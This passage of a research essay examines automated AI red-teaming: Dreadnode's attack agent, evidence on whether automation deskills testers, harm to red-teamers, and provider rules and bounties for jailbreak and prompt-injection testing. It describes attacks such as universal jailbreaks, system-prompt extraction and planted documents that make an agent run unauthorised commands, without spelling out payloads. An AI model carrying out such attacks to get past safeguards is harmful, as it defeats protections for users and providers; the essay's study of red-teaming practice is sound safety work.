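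Dheekonda defended Dreadnode's agent by saying that its techniques were already public. He told Help Net Security that the greater danger is that organisations fail to test their systems before real attackers do. He also accepted that combining attacks now takes less scripting skill.

That concession matters because the paper presents saving skill and effort as the agent's main benefit. If defenders needed weeks to combine known techniques, unskilled attackers needed at least as long, and the agent removes that obstacle for both. Well-funded attackers could probably build a similar agent themselves, so releasing one makes the most difference to small groups of attackers and defenders.

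How much defenders gain from the findings depends on what they can do with them. A model's developer can retrain it on the findings. A company that builds on someone else's model can add filters, restrict what its product may do or switch to another supplier, but it can't repair the model itself.

A hosted service offers a compromise, because the host can check its users, record their attacks and close accounts. Dreadnode's platform already records every trial, but the company has also put the agent's code online and cannot take back the copies.

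## The argument that automation erodes red-teamers' skill

The operator in the Llama Scout test directed hundreds of attacks without writing any of them. If most red-teaming comes to look like this, experienced testers may lose skills they no longer use, and beginners may never acquire them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn to attack systems by trying attacks and seeing what happens.
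2. Automation takes over this practice, starting with the easy tasks.
3. The work left to people, such as choosing goals, judging results and finding new kinds of attack, requires the same skill.
4. Later generations of red-teamers will therefore supervise automated attacks less well than the present one.

### From control rooms to security testing

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied this reasoning to industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer is normally in control and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can, so the operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate and loses the practice that came from the easier ones.

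Bainbridge, a psychologist, thought automation left operators badly prepared for emergencies. Experienced operators can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level by hand in a few actions, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner in an emergency, which demands more skill than usual.

She argued that knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. She reported that some people worried that automated plants still depended on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She cited no measurement of how fast unused skills decline.

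Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, quote that passage in a warning about penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses. They expect AI to take over the tasks on which beginners learn, such as running routine scans, sorting support tickets and reading logs. The industry could then end up with people who can run a powerful agent but can't work out why it failed or solve a problem that it can't.

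They also see a risk to safety. Companies often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. A person who lacks the expertise to spot a mistake, or who trusts the agent more than their own judgment, may approve a destructive action.

Happe and colleagues draw their evidence for this part of their argument from other fields. They write that studies in medicine have shown a loss of independent ability, but they don't name the studies. One of the two works they cite on reduced mental effort is a survey in which office workers assessed themselves.

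### Who does AI red-teaming

AI red-teamers are a much more varied group than control-room operators. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four groups. Companies hire specialists, such as security analysts and doctors, for their knowledge. Outsourcing firms supply contractors, who are paid by the hour or task and usually follow set guidelines. Gig workers find tasks on crowdsourcing sites and often start with little expertise. Volunteers take part out of interest or to learn.

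Red-teamers' working conditions also differ. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) says that employees have the most job security, but that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment and non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Some outside experts receive software credits or prestige instead of money. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, including children, attacked leading chatbots at the hacking conference DEF CON.

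The skill argument applies to some red-teamers more than others. Specialists who attack models every week are at risk of losing skill, while someone who spends an afternoon red-teaming at a conference has little to lose. Gig workers risk not developing skill in the first place. Zhang and colleagues point out that these workers can build expertise over time, but they can't do so if a program takes their tasks.

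Zhang and colleagues say companies automate red-teaming for three main reasons: it saves time and money, spares people from harmful material, and lets one method test many systems. They respond to each reason with a lesson from content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts on social media.

When platforms automated moderation to process more posts at lower cost, moderators had to keep up without extra support. Many left, and some sued. Zhang and colleagues respond to the case for saving time and money by emphasizing proficiency. They want red-teaming tools that make people better at the work, for example by generating variations on a prompt that an expert has written.

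Their second concern is agency, the ability of red-teamers to shape the work and make real decisions in it. Automated filters can wrongly flag harmless posts, and moderators then spend time clearing these instead of judging difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues worry that removing red-teamers from the work to protect them will also remove their ability to oversee it.

The third is knowledge of context. Moderators who handled terrorist material for a long time learned to judge it better. Automated systems, by contrast, removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech on Facebook during the crisis in Myanmar. An attack program built to work on any system may similarly miss harms that depend on a community's norms.

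This argument relies on analogy, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare red-teamers who used automation with others who didn't. The analogy also suggests that the effects of automation depend heavily on management. Moderators suffered partly because companies raised their workload without raising support, and a company could automate red-teaming without repeating that mistake.

### What practice teaches, and what the remaining work needs

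Red-teamers plausibly learn to attack models through practice. In Scale AI's 2024 experiment, they dropped tactics that failed against a new defence and found others. But the experiment didn't measure how much people improve with practice, so some of their ability may have come from general knowledge or a feel for language, which automation wouldn't take away. Bainbridge's most vivid example, the smooth control of an industrial plant, involves physical timing that red-teamers don't need. Her points about knowledge apply better to red-teaming, because a red-teamer who guesses why a model refused, tests the guess and sees the result is learning in the way she described.

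There is some evidence that automation takes over the easy tasks first. The AI agents that Dreadnode tested in 2025 did far better on easy Crucible challenges than on hard ones. But hard tasks may follow. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of one research tool for penetration testing rose at least 16-fold with the models released around November 2025. If programs also become better than people at hard attacks, it will matter less whether people can still write such attacks, and the argument will depend on whether supervisors need that skill.

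Automation also removes practice only if managers let it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. This should be much easier in red-teaming, because attacking a test copy of a model endangers nobody and platforms such as Crucible are free. The main obstacle is probably cost, since an employer who bought an attack program to save staff time has little reason to pay people to do the same work more slowly.

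Simulators also have limits, because operators can't rehearse faults that nobody knows about. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

The argument's weakest premise is that the work left to humans requires the same skill as writing jailbreaks. Choosing goals depends mostly on knowing how people might misuse a system, and judging answers depends mostly on knowing the subject, so someone who had never written a jailbreak could do either job well.

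Automation can even give people more practice at judging, though the work may be tiring. Happe and colleagues describe what happened to the volunteers who maintain cURL, a widely used networking tool, when AI made it easy to write reports of security flaws. In 2025, only 5% of the reports submitted for a reward were valid, down from a long-term average of 15%. The quality later improved so much that the maintainers spent hours a day on good reports.

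The premise is more convincing for interpreting failed attacks. If a program reports no successful attacks, either the target is robust or the attacks were poor, and the report may look the same either way. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A weak attacker model doesn't fail obviously, so a person has to know what a competent attack looks like to notice the failure.

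Finding new kinds of attack probably draws on the same knowledge, because red-teamers will struggle to see what a program has left out if they don't know what else it could have tried. The ability to find new attacks matters more because attacker models tend to converge on a few tactics.

A red-teamer reviewing a model before release may have days, and can ask a colleague or run a second program, whereas Bainbridge's operators may have only minutes to act and little information when a plant fails. A less skilled red-teamer could use these advantages to make up for some lost ability, but only if they realised that something was wrong.

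### Evidence from endoscopy

Neither Happe and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cite a study that has measured skill loss in red-teamers. The experiments that compared human attackers with programs did not measure it either, because they did not retest the same people after a period of automated work. It is therefore unknown whether automation has made any red-teamer less skilled.

The nearest measurement comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others.

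The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had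 no data on how long they spent looking.

Chance could also have played a part. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, by 12.1 and 8.4 points, and by less than 4 points at each of the other two. This pattern would appear if the first two centres had happened to have an unusually good autumn.

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. A change in patients would explain why both rates were lower. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. Researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it over the same months, then test them all unaided, to distinguish between these explanations.

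Even if AI did cause the fall, the study isn't a close match for the skill argument. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had hardly stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, focused and responsible, a change in behaviour that might be quick to reverse.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial of what happens when the software is removed. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

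| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland, where doctors were switching back and forth, may disappear once doctors stop using the software. But their result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so it doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

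The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their detection rate still looks higher than before they used it, but three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase, and the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the examinations. The doctors had also gained many months of experience by then, which could have hidden some harm from the software. The trial had no comparison group that learned without AI.

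Other endoscopy studies are more encouraging. In one three-year study, detection rates without AI did not decline after doctors began using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls that study a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

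All of these doctors still handled the camera and examined the bowel themselves while the software marked suspicious spots. The Llama Scout operator, by contrast, handed over all the attack writing. Automation takes much more practice away from a red-teamer than from an endoscopist, so the lack of a clear loss of skill in endoscopy is only weak reassurance.

### Scanners and short-lived techniques

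Security testing has been partly automated before. Scanners such as Nessus check systems for known weaknesses, and Metasploit supplies ready-made attacks, but neither tool ended the need for experts. Happe and colleagues write that penetration testing still usually involves exploring a system by hand, and they cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. On this view, attacker models will take over the routine work and free people to look for less obvious problems.

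Happe and colleagues think AI agents differ from these earlier tools. A scanner follows fixed rules, gives much the same result every time and needs a skilled person to interpret its output. An agent decides what to try next, which was the tester's job between scans. The history of scanners therefore shows that expertise can survive the automation of routine checks, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a program takes over the exploring. A profession can also survive while its members lose particular skills. Happe and colleagues cite no test of whether people who learned the job with scanners are worse at finding flaws by hand.

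A second reply is that AI red-teaming is too new for red-teamers to have much skill to lose. It became common only around 2022, and Gillespie and colleagues describe its practices as still forming. Its techniques also stop working quickly because developers train their models to resist them, so a red-teamer who forgets a jailbreak from 2023 has probably lost nothing useful.

This reply holds for particular tricks but not for the ability to find new ones. If techniques expire every few months, a tester who stops practising for a year may fall further behind than someone in a slower field. Automation is about as old as the craft, since DeepMind's researchers were already using one model to attack another in 2022. Red-teamers therefore never had a long period of purely manual work like the one that trained Bainbridge's operators. The current generation of experts may be small as a result, and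 how beginners learn is probably more urgent than how much the experts forget.

### Practice that can harm the person doing it

Even if manual practice builds skill, there is a good reason to reduce it. Red-teamers may have to play a racist or an abuser to find out what a model will produce, then read and document the result. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this interactional labour. Unlike content moderators, who review harmful material that others have made, red-teamers help to create it.

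Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers report poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt. Some describe moral injury, the distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's values. These accounts establish that the work harms some people, but not how many. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming study felt positively about their tasks.

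One explanation of why attacking a machine could harm the attacker draws on research in virtual reality. In one experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner who made mistakes in a memory task. They showed signs of stress, although they knew that the learner wasn't a person. The reaction was weaker when they could only exchange text with the learner, which is the version closest to attacking a chatbot. Short-term stress in a laboratory is also very different from the lasting symptoms that some red-teamers report.

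Pendse and colleagues argue that employers have a duty to protect red-teamers from psychological harm, as from any other workplace hazard. They look for ways to do this in professions with similar demands, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. OpenAI's guidance on external red-teaming already recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Confidentiality often prevents red-teamers from discussing their work outside the organisation, which makes support harder to find. Many also aren't full-time employees, so they may lack benefits that would help pay for care.

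Automation could spare people the role-play, since the attacker model would write the abusive prompts, but they might still have to read the answers. A reviewer who opens only the successful attacks from an automated run sees one harmful answer after another, whereas a person attacking a well-defended model by hand sees mostly refusals. Unless a company limits how much each person reads, its red-teamers could end up doing the work of content moderators.

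Protecting red-teamers from harmful material conflicts less with preserving their skill than it seems to. They can practise writing attacks on harmless goals, such as making a model print a fixed phrase, much as players do in capture-the-flag challenges. Learning to judge harm is harder because it requires some contact with harmful material. To limit the effects of that contact, Zhang and colleagues suggest training sets that become more severe in stages, and software that makes disturbing images less realistic but leaves enough detail for a reviewer to identify them.

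## Studies of people learning security work with AI help

A search found no study of how beginners learn AI red-teaming. The closest evidence comes from ordinary security exercises and from programming. Two capture-the-flag studies from February 2026 recorded how well people did with AI help, but neither tested what they could do without it afterwards. A randomised experiment with programmers included such a test, and those who had used AI had learned less on average.

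### How a score can rise without any learning

Suppose a learner takes two tests six months apart, each with 20 equally hard challenges. Working alone, the learner could solve 4 on either test. At the first test, the learner's AI tool can solve 10, including 3 of those 4. If together they solve every challenge that either could solve alone, they solve 11, or 55%.

By the second test, the tool's maker has released a better model that can solve 15 challenges, again including 3 of the 4 that the learner can solve alone. Together, the learner and the tool now solve 16 of the 20 challenges, or 80%. The learner's score with the tool has risen by 25 percentage points, but they can still solve only 20% without it.

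The pair can also get the same score when the learner has improved. If the learner had improved enough to solve 9 challenges alone, and the new tool could solve 8 of those, the pair would still solve 16. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to test the learner again without the tool.

Fan and colleagues found a similar result in an essay-writing experiment with 117 participants, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews. Participants who used ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the researchers detected no difference in how much people learned or how well they applied it elsewhere. A study of that size could miss a small difference.

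### A 24-hour competition with an AI assistant

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour capture-the-flag event on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a competition. The 17 new challenges covered ordinary security subjects, such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code).

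Participants could use a chat assistant that ran several Claude models and recorded their conversations. They also rated their own security knowledge and reported how many security challenges they had previously solved with AI, which the researchers used to measure AI expertise.

Among people with little security knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Of the three people with at least intermediate security knowledge but little AI expertise, two also solved at most one. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for gaps in security knowledge, and that some people who know the subject do badly because they can't get usable help from AI or check the help they get.

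The second conclusion is based on only two people. The first is also uncertain, because the measure of AI expertise counts practice at security challenges. Everyone rated high in AI expertise had already solved more than five such challenges with AI, so they may have done well because the challenges were familiar.

The group sizes are also inconsistent. According to the paper's breakdown, 22 participants had little security knowledge and 22 had little AI expertise. If only three of the second group knew more about security, the other 19 had little of either. That leaves three people with little security knowledge and high AI expertise, and a group of three can't produce a figure of 64%. The researchers may have left out some participants or grouped them differently.

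The conversations give better evidence of how people worked. Before the event, 80% expected to use the assistant for trial and error, but they most often gave it the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They also ran its suggestions with little checking. After the assistant suggested a command, users took a median of 23 seconds to report the result, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and thought that users were passing commands and results between the assistant and the computer without assessing the steps themselves.

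People with more AI expertise succeeded on 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with less. The best users told the assistant what they suspected and gave it relevant results. For example, one high-scoring team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. High-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early on and divide later ones into smaller tasks, while low-scoring teams asked specific questions at first and delegated more as time passed.

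Some of the least knowledgeable teams repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. The paper reports that this worked 13% of the time, but its appendix defines that figure as the share of cases that failed, so it is unclear how often the tactic worked.

Tang and colleagues found signs of learning. One participant with no security experience kept asking for information, used the answers in later tasks and finished second among the complete beginners. This person said the assistant had helped them solve several challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise, but that describes their performance with the tool. The researchers didn't test participants without AI before or after the event, and they had no comparison group that competed without it.

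The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges with no human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. A person who understood none of the challenges could therefore have beaten most teams by giving them all to that agent, so a high score in such a competition is now weak evidence of the competitor's skill.

The agent's developers then helped it with the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two more, and the new total of 5,700 points would have won. In one case, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a graphical program on a computer without a screen. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested where else to look. This somewhat supports the premise that supervising an automated attack takes the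 same skill as carrying one out. However, the developers had already seen where their agent failed, which made it easier to know when to step in.

### One novice over almost a year

The second study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), describes how a single novice learned to solve capture-the-flag challenges with CAI, an AI agent that suggests an approach, runs security tools and interprets their output. The novice was Schachner, then a computer science student, who had about six years' experience operating computer systems but had never attempted such a challenge.

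After practising on beginner challenges, Schachner attempted five from a national Austrian competition. The researchers also surveyed 29 people who had tried that competition. Between 4 and 18 of them had attempted each challenge.

| Challenge | Did Schachner solve it? | Her hours | Average hours in the survey | Her attempts | Average attempts in the survey |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CorpoFeed | Yes | 7.0 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
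| Cyber-Gateway | Yes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia | Yes | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream | No | 10.0 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | Yes | 4.0 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

She solved four of the five, two of them faster than average, but made more attempts than average on every one. Each attempt was fairly quick. Schachner and Wachter suggest that trying many approaches quickly could help beginners learn strategy. It could, but guessing would produce the same numbers.

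The survey is also weak evidence of how well people perform without AI. Only 31% of respondents said they had no experience using AI in security testing, so some of the others may have used it on these challenges. Respondents also reported their own times, and those who did well may have been more willing to answer.

Schachner wrote in a questionnaire at the end of the study that she believed she could now do beginner-level tasks without AI but might need help with advanced techniques. The study did not test whether she could. She may be right, since she had spent most of a year on the subject, but she might have learned as much in that time from a textbook or a human teacher.

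The study is more useful for understanding why people never start. Schachner had found these competitions intimidating and didn't know how to begin. The agent gave her a list of possible approaches and split the work into steps, and by the end she was more ready to take part. A tool that gets people to begin could increase the number who eventually become skilled, even if each of them learns more slowly. But this is one person's account, and the tool's developers supported the study and have written teaching material with both researchers.

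### Programmers learning a library with or without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers that tested what people can do once they no longer have AI help. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could.

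All 52 participants had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main concepts.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI about 65%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 100 experiments. The paper gives the gap as 17%, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is 15%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67% in its summary.

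The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All of them completed the second task, whereas four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by solving these problems themselves. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it varied access to AI, not the number of errors.

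They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its 26 members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
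| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who asked only for results. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may both ask better questions and score higher on any quiz. The groups were also tiny. The seven people who asked only about concepts were the largest group among those who did well, and they scored about the same as programmers without AI. On these figures, asking about concepts preserved learning but didn't improve it.

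Programmers who typed the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

The experiment covered one library, Trio, and lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks. Participants received a flat fee and had no particular reason to remember the library. A longer study could find that the gap closes with experience, or that it widens as people come to rely on the assistant.

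Other experiments show that AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of their 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

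Participants in all of these studies chose how to use the AI, so the same doubt about cause applies. Still, the pattern recurs across different tasks, which suggests that how someone uses AI matters at least as much as whether they use it.

### From a Python library to adversarial prompts

Some of this should apply to red-teaming, because a beginner who works out why their adversarial prompt failed is doing much the same as a programmer who fixes an error. The wide gap on error-finding questions is also a concern for people who supervise automated attacks, because they have to recognise when a run has failed for a bad reason.

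But people usually learn less from a failed prompt than from a failed program. An error message often identifies the faulty line, while a refusal seldom shows which part of the prompt caused it, and the same prompt may work on the next try. Beginners who practise by hand could therefore learn more slowly than the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study. An assistant that suggested explanations might help them more, if the explanations were right.

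The assistant in the experiment could also solve both tasks whenever someone asked. But an attacker model often fails against a well-defended target, so a learner can't always copy a working answer. Some learners will then think about the problem, as the best users in the competition did, while others will just ask the model for another attempt.

Jailbreaks also use ordinary language, so a new red-teamer doesn't have to learn a notation and may have more to learn about how models behave than about writing. The quiz tested that kind of understanding and left out code writing. A similar test for red-teamers would also have to include attacks on a target they hadn't seen before.

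Attack agents do more of the work than a chat assistant does. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more learning with agents, because people who don't even have to write a question think less about the task. They tested only a chat assistant, though. Their experiment is some evidence that beginners who leave every attack to an agent will learn little, but it isn't enough to estimate how much less they will learn.

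Anyone who repeats the experiment with red-teamers will also need to make sure that the comparison group works without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after a clearer warning. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Teaching designs, mostly untested

Tang and colleagues propose an educational division for capture-the-flag competitions, with an assistant that limits its help. Learners would have to state a guess and their reasons for it before seeing a hint. The first hints would explain ideas, and only later ones would give steps. The assistant would give less specific help as learners improved.

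The proposal responds to a known problem. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which AI hints helped beginner programmers fix errors, but the advantage disappeared when the hints stopped. Nobody has tested the proposed division, and a contestant under time pressure could type any guess to unlock the next hint. The division would probably work better in a class, where a teacher can read the guesses.

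The idea would be easy to adapt to red-teaming. A student could work on a harmless goal and, after each failed prompt, write down a possible cause and a way to check it before an attacker model offers a variation. The student would still practice diagnosing failures, the step that automation most easily removes, but this too is untested.

Shen and Tamkin point to the learning modes in some AI products, which are meant to build understanding as well as finish the task, but their experiment didn't include one. Schachner and Wachter think agents can help show beginners how the parts of an attack fit together, but they warn about overreliance. They base this on Schachner's own experience.

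*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial, outside security, of a system that teaches through realistic situations and practical work. Its users gained more immediate knowledge than users of a plain assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Their advantage over users of an AI that acted as a teacher was 0.34 (−0.10 to 0.82), which could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from having an AI that teaches at all, which would be easier to set up than a simulated workplace.

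Universities have also begun to teach attacks on AI systems. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students jailbreak models, extract their hidden instructions and carry out a prompt injection on a review site. In another exercise, they plant a document that makes an agent run an unauthorised command. A course like this would be a good place to compare students who learn with an attacker model and students who learn by writing attacks by hand.

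## Rules on who may test, how far and with what tools

Students on a university course attack systems their teachers set up for them. Anyone who tries the same attacks on a commercial product usually breaks the provider's terms and looks to the provider like any other abuser. Using an attacker model makes a tester look even more like one, because the model can send prompts at a rate that suggests automation. In the Llama Scout test, Dreadnode's agent made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, or about 43 a minute. Mulla and colleagues had classed Crucible users as running a script if they sent more than 40 requests within a minute.

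The provider can see the content of such prompts but not the sender's purpose. Suppose 1,000 accounts send large numbers of forbidden requests in a month, and honest testers own ten of them. If the provider bans all 1,000, it will be right 99% of the time but will have banned every honest tester. The mistake does little harm to the provider, but a tester may lose an account they need for the rest of their work.

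In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that AI companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the researchers. People who type their prompts by hand also run this risk. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen during the investigation.

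### What providers allow

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals set the default rules for ChatGPT users. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), makes some exceptions and pays people who report certain kinds of flaw. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy and its consumer terms set similar defaults for Claude. IBM (2025) offers a safe harbour for security research in general.

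| Rules | Adversarial testing | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms of use | No bypassing of safety measures | No automated extraction of output |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Covers injections that hijack agents, but not jailbreaks in general | A way round OpenAI's anti-automation controls counts as a flaw |
| Anthropic's policy and terms | Jailbreaks and injections aimed at harmful output need prior authorisation | Scripts only through an API key, or with permission |
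| IBM's safe harbour | Covers good-faith investigation of security flaws | Its definition of good faith depends on purpose and care, not on tools |

Anthropic's rules depend much more on what a prompt is meant to do than on who or what wrote it. A customer with an API key, a code that identifies the account behind a program's requests, can send thousands of ordinary requests from a script but needs permission to send even one jailbreak typed by hand. A tester who uses an attacker model needs the same permission as one who doesn't, though using the model is more likely to attract attention.

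IBM defines good-faith research as testing that avoids harm and produces information used mainly to make systems more secure or safe. This definition fits prompt injection, which resembles an ordinary security flaw. A chatbot's racist answer is less clearly a security flaw, so a tester looking for such answers would want IBM's written confirmation first.

OpenAI's bounty covers injections that make a user's agent leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks that worked by chance, but it also excludes some that could do serious damage. An injection that works on one agent in 20 doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who gets it in front of 100 agents can expect about five successes. Automated testing is especially good at finding such attacks because a program can repeat an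 attempt often enough to detect one that rarely works.

Under OpenAI's anti-automation clause, a person who finds a way past the limits on scripts can report it as a flaw, but this does not give them permission to use it to run 10,000 jailbreaks.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public programme but rewards some privately. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To earn it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats an entire biosafety challenge set by OpenAI. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic opened a comparable programme in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the filters it was then testing.

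The secrecy is easier to defend in biology than elsewhere, since a working jailbreak could help someone do great harm before the company fixes it. But it also stops the tester from warning the public if the company does nothing. The verified-access programmes described earlier cover only cybersecurity, so they don't fill this gap.

Unpaid research has had some protection for longer. By July 2024, OpenAI was promising safe harbour to people who studied its models' behaviour within its policy, although it normally paid nothing for their findings and asked them to submit these on a separate form.

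Invited testers have much more freedom. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chooses which version of a model each group of outside testers receives. Testers can use a version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, or the finished product to learn what users could get from it. OpenAI also chooses the interface, so invited testers know beforehand whether they may automate their tests. API access lets them run programs, while the ordinary product interface keeps them closer to what users do.

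Testing by invitation lets the company decide who tests and what they look at. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly because independence reduces conflicts of interest, but a tester who depends on the company for the next invitation is less independent than one who needs no invitation.

### Promises not to sue or ban

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for legal and technical protections for researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts for this work. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

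A company can decide whether to sue after it has seen what a researcher did and reported, but it has to decide whether to suspend an account while the attack is still going on, often using a program that reacts to suspicious traffic. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help select researchers for access, and that someone independent review appeals against suspensions.

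For automated tests, the second promise is probably more valuable, because a suspension can end a run within minutes. An appeal that succeeds a month later may come too late if the developer has replaced the model by then. OpenAI's 2024 policy adopted at least part of the legal promise.

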